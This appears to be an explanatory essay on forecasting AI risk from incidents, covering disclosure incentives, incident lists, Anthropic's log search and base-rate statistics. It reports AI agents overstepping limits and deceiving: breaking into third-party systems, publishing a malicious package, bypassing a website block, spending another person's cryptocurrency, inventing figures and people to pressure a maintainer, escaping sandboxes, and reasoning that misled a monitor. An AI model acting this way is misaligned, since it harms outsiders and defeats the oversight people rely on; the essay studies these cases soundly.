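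Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers had used Claude when they could have used a private model that no American company was watching. Saade concluded that they wanted to be seen, possibly to send Washington a message. The second filter is a simpler explanation. Anthropic can only catch groups that use Claude, so a more careful group with its own model would not appear in Anthropic's reports, however many companies it broke into.

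### PromptLock

On the morning of 26 August 2025, Anton Cherepanov of the Slovak security company ESET found an unusual piece of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it later that day as the first known AI-powered ransomware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025).

As ESET (2025) explained, PromptLock contained plain-language instructions for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rather than the ready-made malicious code found in ordinary ransomware. When PromptLock ran, the model wrote small programs to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them. Security software has more trouble recognising this code because the model writes it anew each time.

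The program was a prototype that researchers at New York University (NYU) had built for a paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). During final testing, they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that ESET found it there and knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned after two days that the program was NYU's. ESET's correction is dated 3 September, eight days after the announcement.

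ESET wrote in its original post that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. It repeated this caveat the next day in a press release headlined "the first AI-powered ransomware". But much of the coverage treated PromptLock as a threat already in circulation. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that presenting PromptLock as being "in the wild" had "really made coverage widespread".

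The correction removed the evidence that criminals were already using software like PromptLock. PromptLock still showed that a modest open-weight model could run the main stages of a ransomware attack under controlled conditions, though the NYU team acknowledged that its prototype could not spread through a network, persist on a machine or use advanced methods to avoid detection.

Criminals did later use AI-powered malware, as Google's analysts observed, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. But PromptLock was not evidence of criminal use, so it still didn't justify updating on such use in August 2025.

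As with the Hugging Face break-in, the first account of what the software did held up better than the guess about who was behind it. In the first days after an incident, forecasters are therefore safer updating on capability than on propensity or criminal intent, which can wait for an investigation. METR thinks a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

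### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

Critics often say that companies publish alarming incidents to advertise how powerful their products are, and there is some truth to this. Anthropic ends its report on GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities the spies exploited also make Claude crucial for defence. ESET sells protection against ransomware. Being first also brings attention, and both companies put "first" in their headlines.

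Companies can also have an incentive to keep incidents quiet. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI didn't disclose the wiki episode for weeks. OpenAI was facing criticism over Hugging Face at the time, according to Reuters, as cited by Engadget. The delay is some evidence that OpenAI did not mainly want to advertise its agents' abilities.

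The two incentives mostly apply to different kinds of incident. A developer that catches foreign spies using its model looks vigilant and powerful. A developer whose own agents get loose may also look powerful, but it looks careless and risks lawsuits and new regulation. One would therefore expect companies to publish the first kind willingly and the second kind late or under pressure. Anthropic voluntarily published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after detecting it, while Hugging Face and the wiki researchers each went public before OpenAI did. This pattern rests on very few cases, though, and OpenAI has since published several unflattering incidents that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

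Exaggeration and secrecy affect a forecast differently. In the earlier worked example, a public incident had a probability of 0.10 if models could break in and 0.005 if they could not. Suppose companies become more secretive and hide half of all such events, whether or not models can break in. The probabilities fall to 0.05 and 0.0025, but their ratio is still 20, so a public incident is as informative as before. A period without one, however, is now weaker evidence that models cannot break in. After such a period, the doubtful forecaster, who started at 30%, should go down to 29.0% instead of 27.9%.

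Exaggeration by companies mainly raises the second probability. If it made an apparent incident four times as likely when models lacked the ability, the ratio would fall from 20 to 5. A forecaster who suspects marketing should therefore give less weight to incidents that companies report. If they also suspect secrecy, they should give less weight to quiet periods too, and the two adjustments are consistent.

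Secrecy can still bias the ratio if the facts of an incident affect whether it is kept secret. A company might hide the incidents that reveal the strongest abilities, perhaps to avoid restrictions on its best model. The public incidents would then understate what AI can do, and no calculation based on them alone could correct this.

### The lists kept by METR and OpenAI

Two lists from 2026 collect multiple incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR uses "incident" more broadly than the definition given earlier, since many of its cases were confined to tests. It collected them mainly for an assessment in February and March that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

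| Where METR found them | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models | 21 |
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

Of the 24 cases from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic, and 13 of those concerned a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. None came from Google or Meta. This more likely reflects how much detail Anthropic publishes than how badly its models behave, because METR included every public case that came with a sufficient description. METR also selected the 18 cases from its own tests. It found over 100 cheating solutions and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

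METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. It found elements of both in 25 cases. No agent in those cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because a case in which the agent had erased all the evidence would be unlikely to get onto the list. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

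OpenAI's list began on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which the company had promised after the wiki episode. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold cases.

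The list had 19 entries by mid-October, and they vary a lot. In one of the first six, a model in training wrote notes telling itself to feel "no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times and harmed nobody. In another, a model used exposed passwords without permission to look for earnings figures for a California county, failed to find them, and made some up. In one of the October cases, which OpenAI rated "critical", a government statistics website blocked an agent's request, and the agent got around the block and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task, and OpenAI discovered this in September.

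Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI may have searched that period hardest because the Hugging Face agents were active around then. The dates therefore don't show that agents have behaved better since. OpenAI has also blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, which should reduce the number of incidents, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity, which should increase the share it finds. Totals for later months will reflect both changes as well as any change in the models.

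OpenAI published the latest entry, from 6 October, within ten days, while the June cases took months. Faster publication helps forecasters, but it will also make incidents seem more frequent for a while, because old and new cases will come out together. Reports about misuse have a similar problem. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report covered one group, and a round-up it published in September 2026 covered 37. The two numbers can't be compared, because the first report described a single campaign and the second surveyed many.

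### What the law requires

Few of these disclosures were clearly required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

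The wiki posts injured nobody, so a duty to report them would depend on the deception clause, and a company could reasonably argue that the clause does or doesn't apply. The law also exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state only has to publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Forecasters therefore may not learn about a particular incident even if the company complies fully.

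OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. An abandoned wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but the wiki episode became public through other people's research.

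Driverless cars face much stricter reporting rules. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage once a year, with penalties for not reporting. Because these reports don't depend on what journalists find interesting, researchers can use them to check records compiled from news coverage.

### What incident databases can show

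Abraham and colleagues made this check with the AI Incident Database, which collects mostly media reports and had about 1,200 incidents by October 2025. They wanted to know whether the database could show what stage a type of harm had reached. Borrowing from public health, they defined six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They assigned a phase to each month twice, once using the database's driverless-car incidents and once using California's mandatory collision reports.

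The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of 85 months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.062 is barely better than chance. The monthly counts were also weakly correlated, at 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although the mandatory reports included collisions throughout.

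The two sources disagree partly because they measure different things. California counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, while the database includes some events outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising. A forecaster interested only in serious crashes might find the database more useful than its kappa suggests. Still, the result means that a database's monthly count can't be used to measure how a risk is changing.

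Abraham and colleagues had more success when they read the individual reports with some knowledge of the industry. They identified the arrival of the company Cruise on California's roads in 2022 and its departure in 2023, which matched important changes in the mandatory data. They had also analysed the mandatory data, so this was not a blind test, but it still suggests that incident details contain information that the totals lose.

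*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies three things that a raw count mixes together. One can write them as

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

where exposure is the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. If a count doubles, any of the three may have doubled. Forecasters usually want the middle term, and a database gives them only the product.

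Another database, the Agent Incident Registry, shows that how a case becomes public strongly affects the statistics. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 602 candidate cases involving AI agents and similar systems, merged the duplicates and kept 487. They recorded separately how each became public and whether anyone suffered real harm.

| How the case became public | Cases | With real harm |
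|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the maker | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the cases involved real harm. That share depends on how many vulnerabilities security researchers reported relative to how many accidents the press covered, so it doesn't measure how risky agents are. If researchers had reported twice as many vulnerabilities, the share would have fallen to about 27% without any agent becoming safer. The result also depends on a few sources. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved real harm, but excluding the ten websites that contributed the most cases raises that share to 40%.

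Other fields have long had this problem. NASA collects voluntary safety reports from people in aviation, and Kumar and colleagues cite its warning that these reports can't be used to estimate how often an event happens or whether it is becoming more common. A database of corporate data breaches carries a warning that legal disclosure requirements skew its contents.

The severity of a known incident is partly a matter of opinion. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in 10 incidents. Their agreement was only "fair", at 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The sample was tiny, but the result is a reason for caution about charts that show incidents becoming more severe. Databases also differ in which events they include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists hazards as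 well as incidents. Its monitor includes PromptLock, although the entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), notes that the ransomware had caused no actual harm.

Incident databases are better at showing what kinds of failure occur. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which someone hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Every benchmark case involves an attacker, but 92 failures in the registry did not. A forecaster who relied on the benchmark would have learned nothing about agents that cause harm without an attacker, and so should update more on an incident of that kind than on another hidden-instruction attack.

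## Base rates: counting the occasions on which nothing happened

Six break-ins by AI agents would be alarming in 100 test runs, but much less so in a million. A base rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which here is the number of runs. News reports usually describe the event and leave out the exposure, so forecasters have to guess it. In summer 2026, however, Anthropic searched its own logs and published both the number of runs it had looked through and the number that had gone wrong.

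### Anthropic's search of its logs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In six of those runs, a model got into a real organisation's systems without permission. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

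Irregular had built the tests, each with a fictional target and a hidden flag for Claude to find. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, searched for it, and broke into a stranger's system.

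In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In September Anthropic reported that this search had found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

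### Choosing a denominator

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although six of the runs are counted in both. Other tests produced far higher rates. In July, AISI ran one hacking test 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on, and according to its *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. One agent invented several people to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise meant to provoke this kind of behaviour.

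| Occasions counted | Runs with harmful or unauthorised action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transcripts of many kinds | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's hacking tests with possible internet access | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's hacking test, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI's hacking test, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 only | 82% of runs | 4 in 5 |

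The right denominator depends on the question. A reasonable rough estimate of how often Anthropic's hacking tests went wrong under the conditions of early 2026 is 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a million more such runs would produce about 43 break-ins. The seventh run was not among the 141,006 runs used for this estimate, so dividing seven by 141,006 would combine results from two separate searches.

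The rate of 1 in 69 million is almost no guide to how a model behaves when it has the chance to do harm, because in most of the transcripts it had no such chance. Adding another 481 million harmless transcripts would halve the rate without making any model safer. The large search does, however, make it less likely that many similar incidents at Anthropic remain hidden.

The rates at the bottom of the table are the most relevant to what Mythos 5 does when its task seems impossible and it has open internet access. These rates also have problems. In Anthropic's exercise, another AI system tried to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

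None of these rates measures capability. A run in which the model never tried to attack an outsider is no evidence that an attack would have failed. A capability rate should be calculated per attempt, rather than per opportunity as for a propensity, so 1 in 23,500 is not the success rate of Claude's attacks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the real company's website was easy for most leading models to exploit because it lacked several common security practices.

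Even the 1 in 23,500 is less exact than it looks. BTW Media argues that the 141,006 runs reviewed can't serve as the denominator of a failure rate, because they differed in model, set-up and opportunity. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) likewise concludes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's July disclosure establishes how often such events recur. If the six runs were independent, a standard 95% interval would be about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. Counting the four attacks on one company as a single event gives an interval of about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

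The unit of counting also matters. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A thousand short runs may therefore give less opportunity for an incident than a hundred long ones. Irregular also says that later disclosures by its other customers involved the same underlying problem, so a forecaster who counted each company's announcement as a new event would count one faulty test several times.

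### Reports of zero

A report that nothing happened needs a denominator as much as a report of an incident does. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had turned up no evidence of agents hacking third parties. If n independent runs contain no events, the highest rate p that is still reasonably compatible with the result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 runs produce no incidents, the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 333. With 100,000 incident-free runs, that upper limit falls to about 1 in 33,000.

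This assumes that the search would have found any event that occurred, and Anthropic's first search shows how that assumption can fail. Its second search recovered all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

AI reviewers can also be misled by the written reasoning in the transcripts they review. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

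Few companies will be able to supply exposure figures like these. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says almost no other developer could run a search on that scale, and points out that it still took until August to find an incident from January.

### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and based this on what Claude had written in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models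 interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Much of the new evidence came from giving the models the same situation many times. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said this about only 1% or so. Anthropic then replayed the moments before the attack with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might be real, but went ahead about as often. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the host was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

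The results for Opus 4.7 were different. The model had already identified the company as real and treated its own access as permitted. When Anthropic inserted a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model accessed the real site fell from about 69% to 23%.

The replays also showed that a single good outcome can be as misleading as a single bad one. In the most reassuring finding in the July report, the internal research model, the most recent of the three, had recognised a real company and stopped its attack. Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten further actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of cases. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its choices were strongly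 correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied on AI systems to classify most of the results, though METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The replays are still better evidence of propensity than the July account because the total number of replays is known.

This evidence also shows why Anthropic's earlier safety tests gave no warning. The company had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits, so its lack of failures on that kind of task reflected a lack of trials.

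### One event and many chances

Suppose one hypothesis says that agents break out of a test once per 100,000 runs, and a rival says once per million. The probability of at least one event in n runs is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

where p is the rate per run. The likelihood ratio then depends on how many runs there were.

| Runs | Chance of at least one event at 1 per 100,000 | Chance at 1 per million | Likelihood ratio |
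|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 |
| 1 million | 99.995% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10 million | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 1.0 |

Suppose an event happens on average either once in 100,000 runs or once in a million. Seeing at least one event in 10,000 runs favours the higher rate by about 10 to 1. Seeing at least one in a million runs favours it by only 1.6 to 1, because both rates make that likely. Seeing at least one in ten million runs provides almost no evidence for either rate over the other.

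The same arithmetic can weaken a claim that an ability exists. If a skilled model gets into a certain kind of system once per 100,000 runs, and an unskilled one does so once per million by guessing a password, then one success in 10,000 runs is good evidence of skill, but at least one success in a million runs is not. A success in the million runs still proves that the system can be entered, but not that the model is good at entering such systems.

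Luck of this kind can't explain much of the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had plenty of chances, but finding and combining several zero-days takes a series of successes, and each additional step required lowers an unskilled model's chance of completing it.

An exact count is far more informative than "at least one". If a million runs contain exactly one event, that count favours the lower rate by about 800 to 1, because the higher rate predicts about ten. Four or more events would favour the higher rate. A news report of a single incident usually establishes only "at least one", so a forecaster should ask how many runs there were and whether anyone counted the other events.

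### Estimating a rate from one event

Forecasters are rarely choosing between just two rates. The gamma–Poisson model lets them consider every possible rate at once. It assumes that events happen independently at a constant rate λ, so that the probability of k events in exposure t follows the Poisson formula:

P(k events) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

The forecaster's prior for λ is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b. One can think of it as the knowledge gained from seeing a events in b units of exposure. Multiplying the prior by the Poisson formula gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b. After one event the new estimate is therefore

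(a + 1) / (b + t)

Two hypothetical forecasters might both expect 0.05 serious incidents a year, or one every 20 years, while differing in how much evidence they have.

| | Little evidence (a = 0.5, b = 10) | Much evidence (a = 5, b = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.05 a year | 0.05 a year |
| After one year with one incident | 0.136 (2.7 times as high) | 0.059 (1.2 times as high) |
| After one year with none | 0.045 | 0.0495 |

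The same incident nearly triples one estimate and barely changes the other. The multiplier equals (1 + 1/a) × b/(b + t), so it depends mainly on a, the number of past events the prior is equivalent to. One AI incident should triple everyone's estimate only if everyone started with very little evidence.

The forecaster with little evidence must also lower their estimate faster in years without incidents. If no further incidents occur, both forecasters will be back at 0.05 exactly 20 years after they started, because both initially expected one incident in 20 years.

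### Fukushima and the risk of a meltdown

Nuclear power is a real example with decades of exposure data. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, calculated how far the accident should raise the estimated rate of meltdowns. They counted ten meltdowns since 1959, treating the three at Fukushima as one, and measured exposure in reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). They compared four statistical models.

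| Model | Estimate for 2010, one meltdown per | Estimate for 2011, one meltdown per | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1,620 reactor-years | 1,500 reactor-years | 8% |
| Gamma–Poisson | 2,460 reactor-years | 2,280 reactor-years | 8% |
| Rate with a steady time trend | 103,000 reactor-years | 31,000 reactor-years | 230% |
| Recent years count for more | 22,600 reactor-years | 510 reactor-years | about 4,300% |

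The gamma–Poisson row uses the formula above. The prior came from an engineering study and was equivalent to observing one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2010, nine meltdowns had occurred in roughly 14,600 reactor-years worldwide, which gives an estimated rate of 10/24,600 per reactor-year. Fukushima raised this only slightly, to about 11/25,000, because the estimate already included the equivalent of ten meltdowns.

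Both models with small increases assume that reactors from 1960 and 2010 are equally dangerous. Most of the meltdowns happened early, when there were few reactors, which suggests that safety improved. The time-trend model allows for this, so its starting rate in 2010 is much lower and an accident then is more surprising.

In the model with the largest increase, evidence loses weight as it ages. At the best-fitting setting, it loses about 19% of its weight each year, so an accident from ten years ago counts for about 13% as much as a new one. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model because their tests rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. Reactors operate for decades, and many share designs, regulators and mistakes. Fukushima's operator and regulator had ignored evidence of large tsunamis in the area that had been available since the 1980s. If similar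 hazards have been overlooked at other plants, one accident is evidence about all of them.

That reasoning supports a larger update than 8%, but the 44-fold rise is hard to accept as a forecast. With 433 reactors in operation, it implies almost one meltdown a year, compared with ten in the previous half-century. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the rise, which its abstract gives as tenfold.

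The answer also depends on what counts as an accident. The published version of *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014) uses three definitions and finds that independence fails once the count includes less serious accidents. Five years after Fukushima, estimates still differed widely. In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016), past events suggest a major accident every 25 years for 400 reactors, while engineering models suggest one every 2,500 years.

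Careless counting can also produce alarming results without any advanced model. Two months after Fukushima, a French newspaper published an article claiming that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was certain. The article divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by 143 reactors and 30 years to get 1.22, and presented the result as a probability above 100%. But 1.22 is the expected number of explosions, which at a constant rate gives a 71% chance of at least one. Three of the four explosions were also part of the same accident, and counting them as one lowers the chance to 46%. The four Claude runs that attacked one company raise the same problem of counting related events separately.

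### When past rates stop applying

One objection to using base rates is that AI changes too fast. Nuclear reactors last for decades, but AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a rate measured on last year's models may not describe this year's.

The objection is largely right about old rates, and Anthropic's tests support it. In the simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In a separate test of whether models try to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary programming work, the rates were 59%, 15% and 0%, in the same order. These rates fell as the models became more capable, so a forecaster can't assume that newer models will always behave worse. Anthropic cautions that in the hacking exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly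 stating that it was simulated.

If last year's months without an incident are weak evidence about next year's models, so is last year's break-in. A consistent forecaster discounts both at the same rate. In the gamma–Poisson model, this means shrinking a and b by the same proportion as time passes, which leaves the estimate unchanged but makes it more sensitive to new data. The next incident will then raise the estimate sharply, and a few months of heavy use without one should lower it noticeably.

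It also helps to forecast the rate and the exposure separately. If better training cuts the rate of harmful behaviour by 60% while companies run ten times as many agents, the number of incidents will still quadruple. Someone who saw only the number of incidents might conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

### How common AI-run attacks are

Nobody has a count of uneventful runs like Anthropic's for attacks by criminals and spies. The closest substitute is a count of published cases. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 cyberattacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. In 197 of them AI assisted a human, in 67 it worked semi-autonomously, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own.

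| Year | Published AI-linked attacks | AI did the attack work, alone or semi-autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

According to the site, it counts reports, which may differ from what happened. Growing publicity alone explains the rise in the share less well than the rise in the total, though reporters may have become more interested in autonomous cases in particular. About half of the 289 have confirmed evidence of AI use, and only 57 come from two or more independent publishers.

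These cases are also a share of AI-linked attacks, not of all attacks. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a much larger number, but an attack can be AI-linked without being run by AI, as when a criminal has a chatbot draft a deceptive email. Citing the 84% alongside the Hugging Face break-in would therefore make autonomous attacks look far more common than the evidence shows.

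*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. The study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so 6.5% is not the rate among all attackers, or even among all those Anthropic caught.

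In spring 2026, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described autonomous AI attacks as "largely aspirational". CSIS considered the breach of nine Mexican government agencies more typical. In that case, one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster but directed every stage. That judgement was soon out of date. By November, Martin reports, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was hearing from organisations in several sectors about attacks that used agent software designed for security testing.

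Attacks that AI runs alone seem to be a small minority of all cyberattacks. The 25 recorded cases cover almost four years, while CSIS reports that a single criminal group, Akira, has hit more than 250 organisations. The comparison is rough because one recorded case can have many victims and many AI-run attacks probably go unrecognised. Even if the true number were ten times higher, a randomly chosen break-in would still be much more likely to have a human in charge.

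## How people revise forecasts after a striking event

Few people count the occasions when nothing happens, so most judge how common something is from memory. They often rely on availability, judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) had people listen to lists of 39 names, for example 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of 99 people asked whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, although it had fewer names on the list.

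Availability, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, works well when people remember common things more easily than rare ones. A nurse who easily recalls dozens of broken wrists but only a few broken collarbones is probably right that wrists break more often. Availability misleads people when fame, recency or press coverage makes an event memorable. People who follow AI can remember the Hugging Face break-in, but not any of the 141,000 test runs at Anthropic in which nothing happened.

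In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the public seemed much more aware of AI than a year before, although the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase. A reader objected in the comments that the forecasters mostly hear from people who react to AI news anyway, and thought most of the wider public had either not heard of the break-in or dismissed it as hype. One of the forecasters agreed that people with no other evidence should trust the survey over the group's impressions.

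### Strength and weight

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguish the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, from its weight, which is how much of it there is or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and weight is how well the writer knows the candidate.

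They told 35 students that a spun coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. The students saw results from different numbers of spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

odds that the coin favours heads = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Only the difference between heads and tails matters, but the students paid more attention to the proportion.

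| Result | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 77% | 85% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

The students were overconfident when the evidence was extreme but scarce, and underconfident when it was plentiful but unimpressive. If people weigh evidence about AI as these students weighed evidence about coins, they will give too much weight to incidents, such as a break-in by AI agents, and too little to benchmarks, such as a time-horizon estimate from a thousand test runs.

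The size of the error also depends on how much the evidence should move a person, which qualifies that prediction. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler ran an online experiment with about 500 people. Participants saw a card from one of two equally likely decks and estimated which deck it had come from. The experimenters varied how much the decks differed, and so how informative the card was.

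People updated too much when the correct answer was only slightly above 50%, and too little when it was far above. The switch came at about 64%. The study found the same pattern in sports betting and in the prices of financial options, so it is not peculiar to card games. A simple curve fits the experimental answers:

perceived strength ≈ 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The explanation offered is that people know which direction to update in but are unsure how far, so they pull every answer towards a moderate one.

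The curve can be applied to the earlier example of a forecaster who starts at 30%, although this goes beyond the experiment, whose participants started at 50%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Correct posterior | Posterior the curve implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public break-in, on whether models have the ability | 20 | 90% | 76% |
| The same break-in, on whether progress is faster than trend | 1.5 | 39% | 40% |
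| A period without one, on whether models have the ability | 0.905 | 27.9% | 26.9% |

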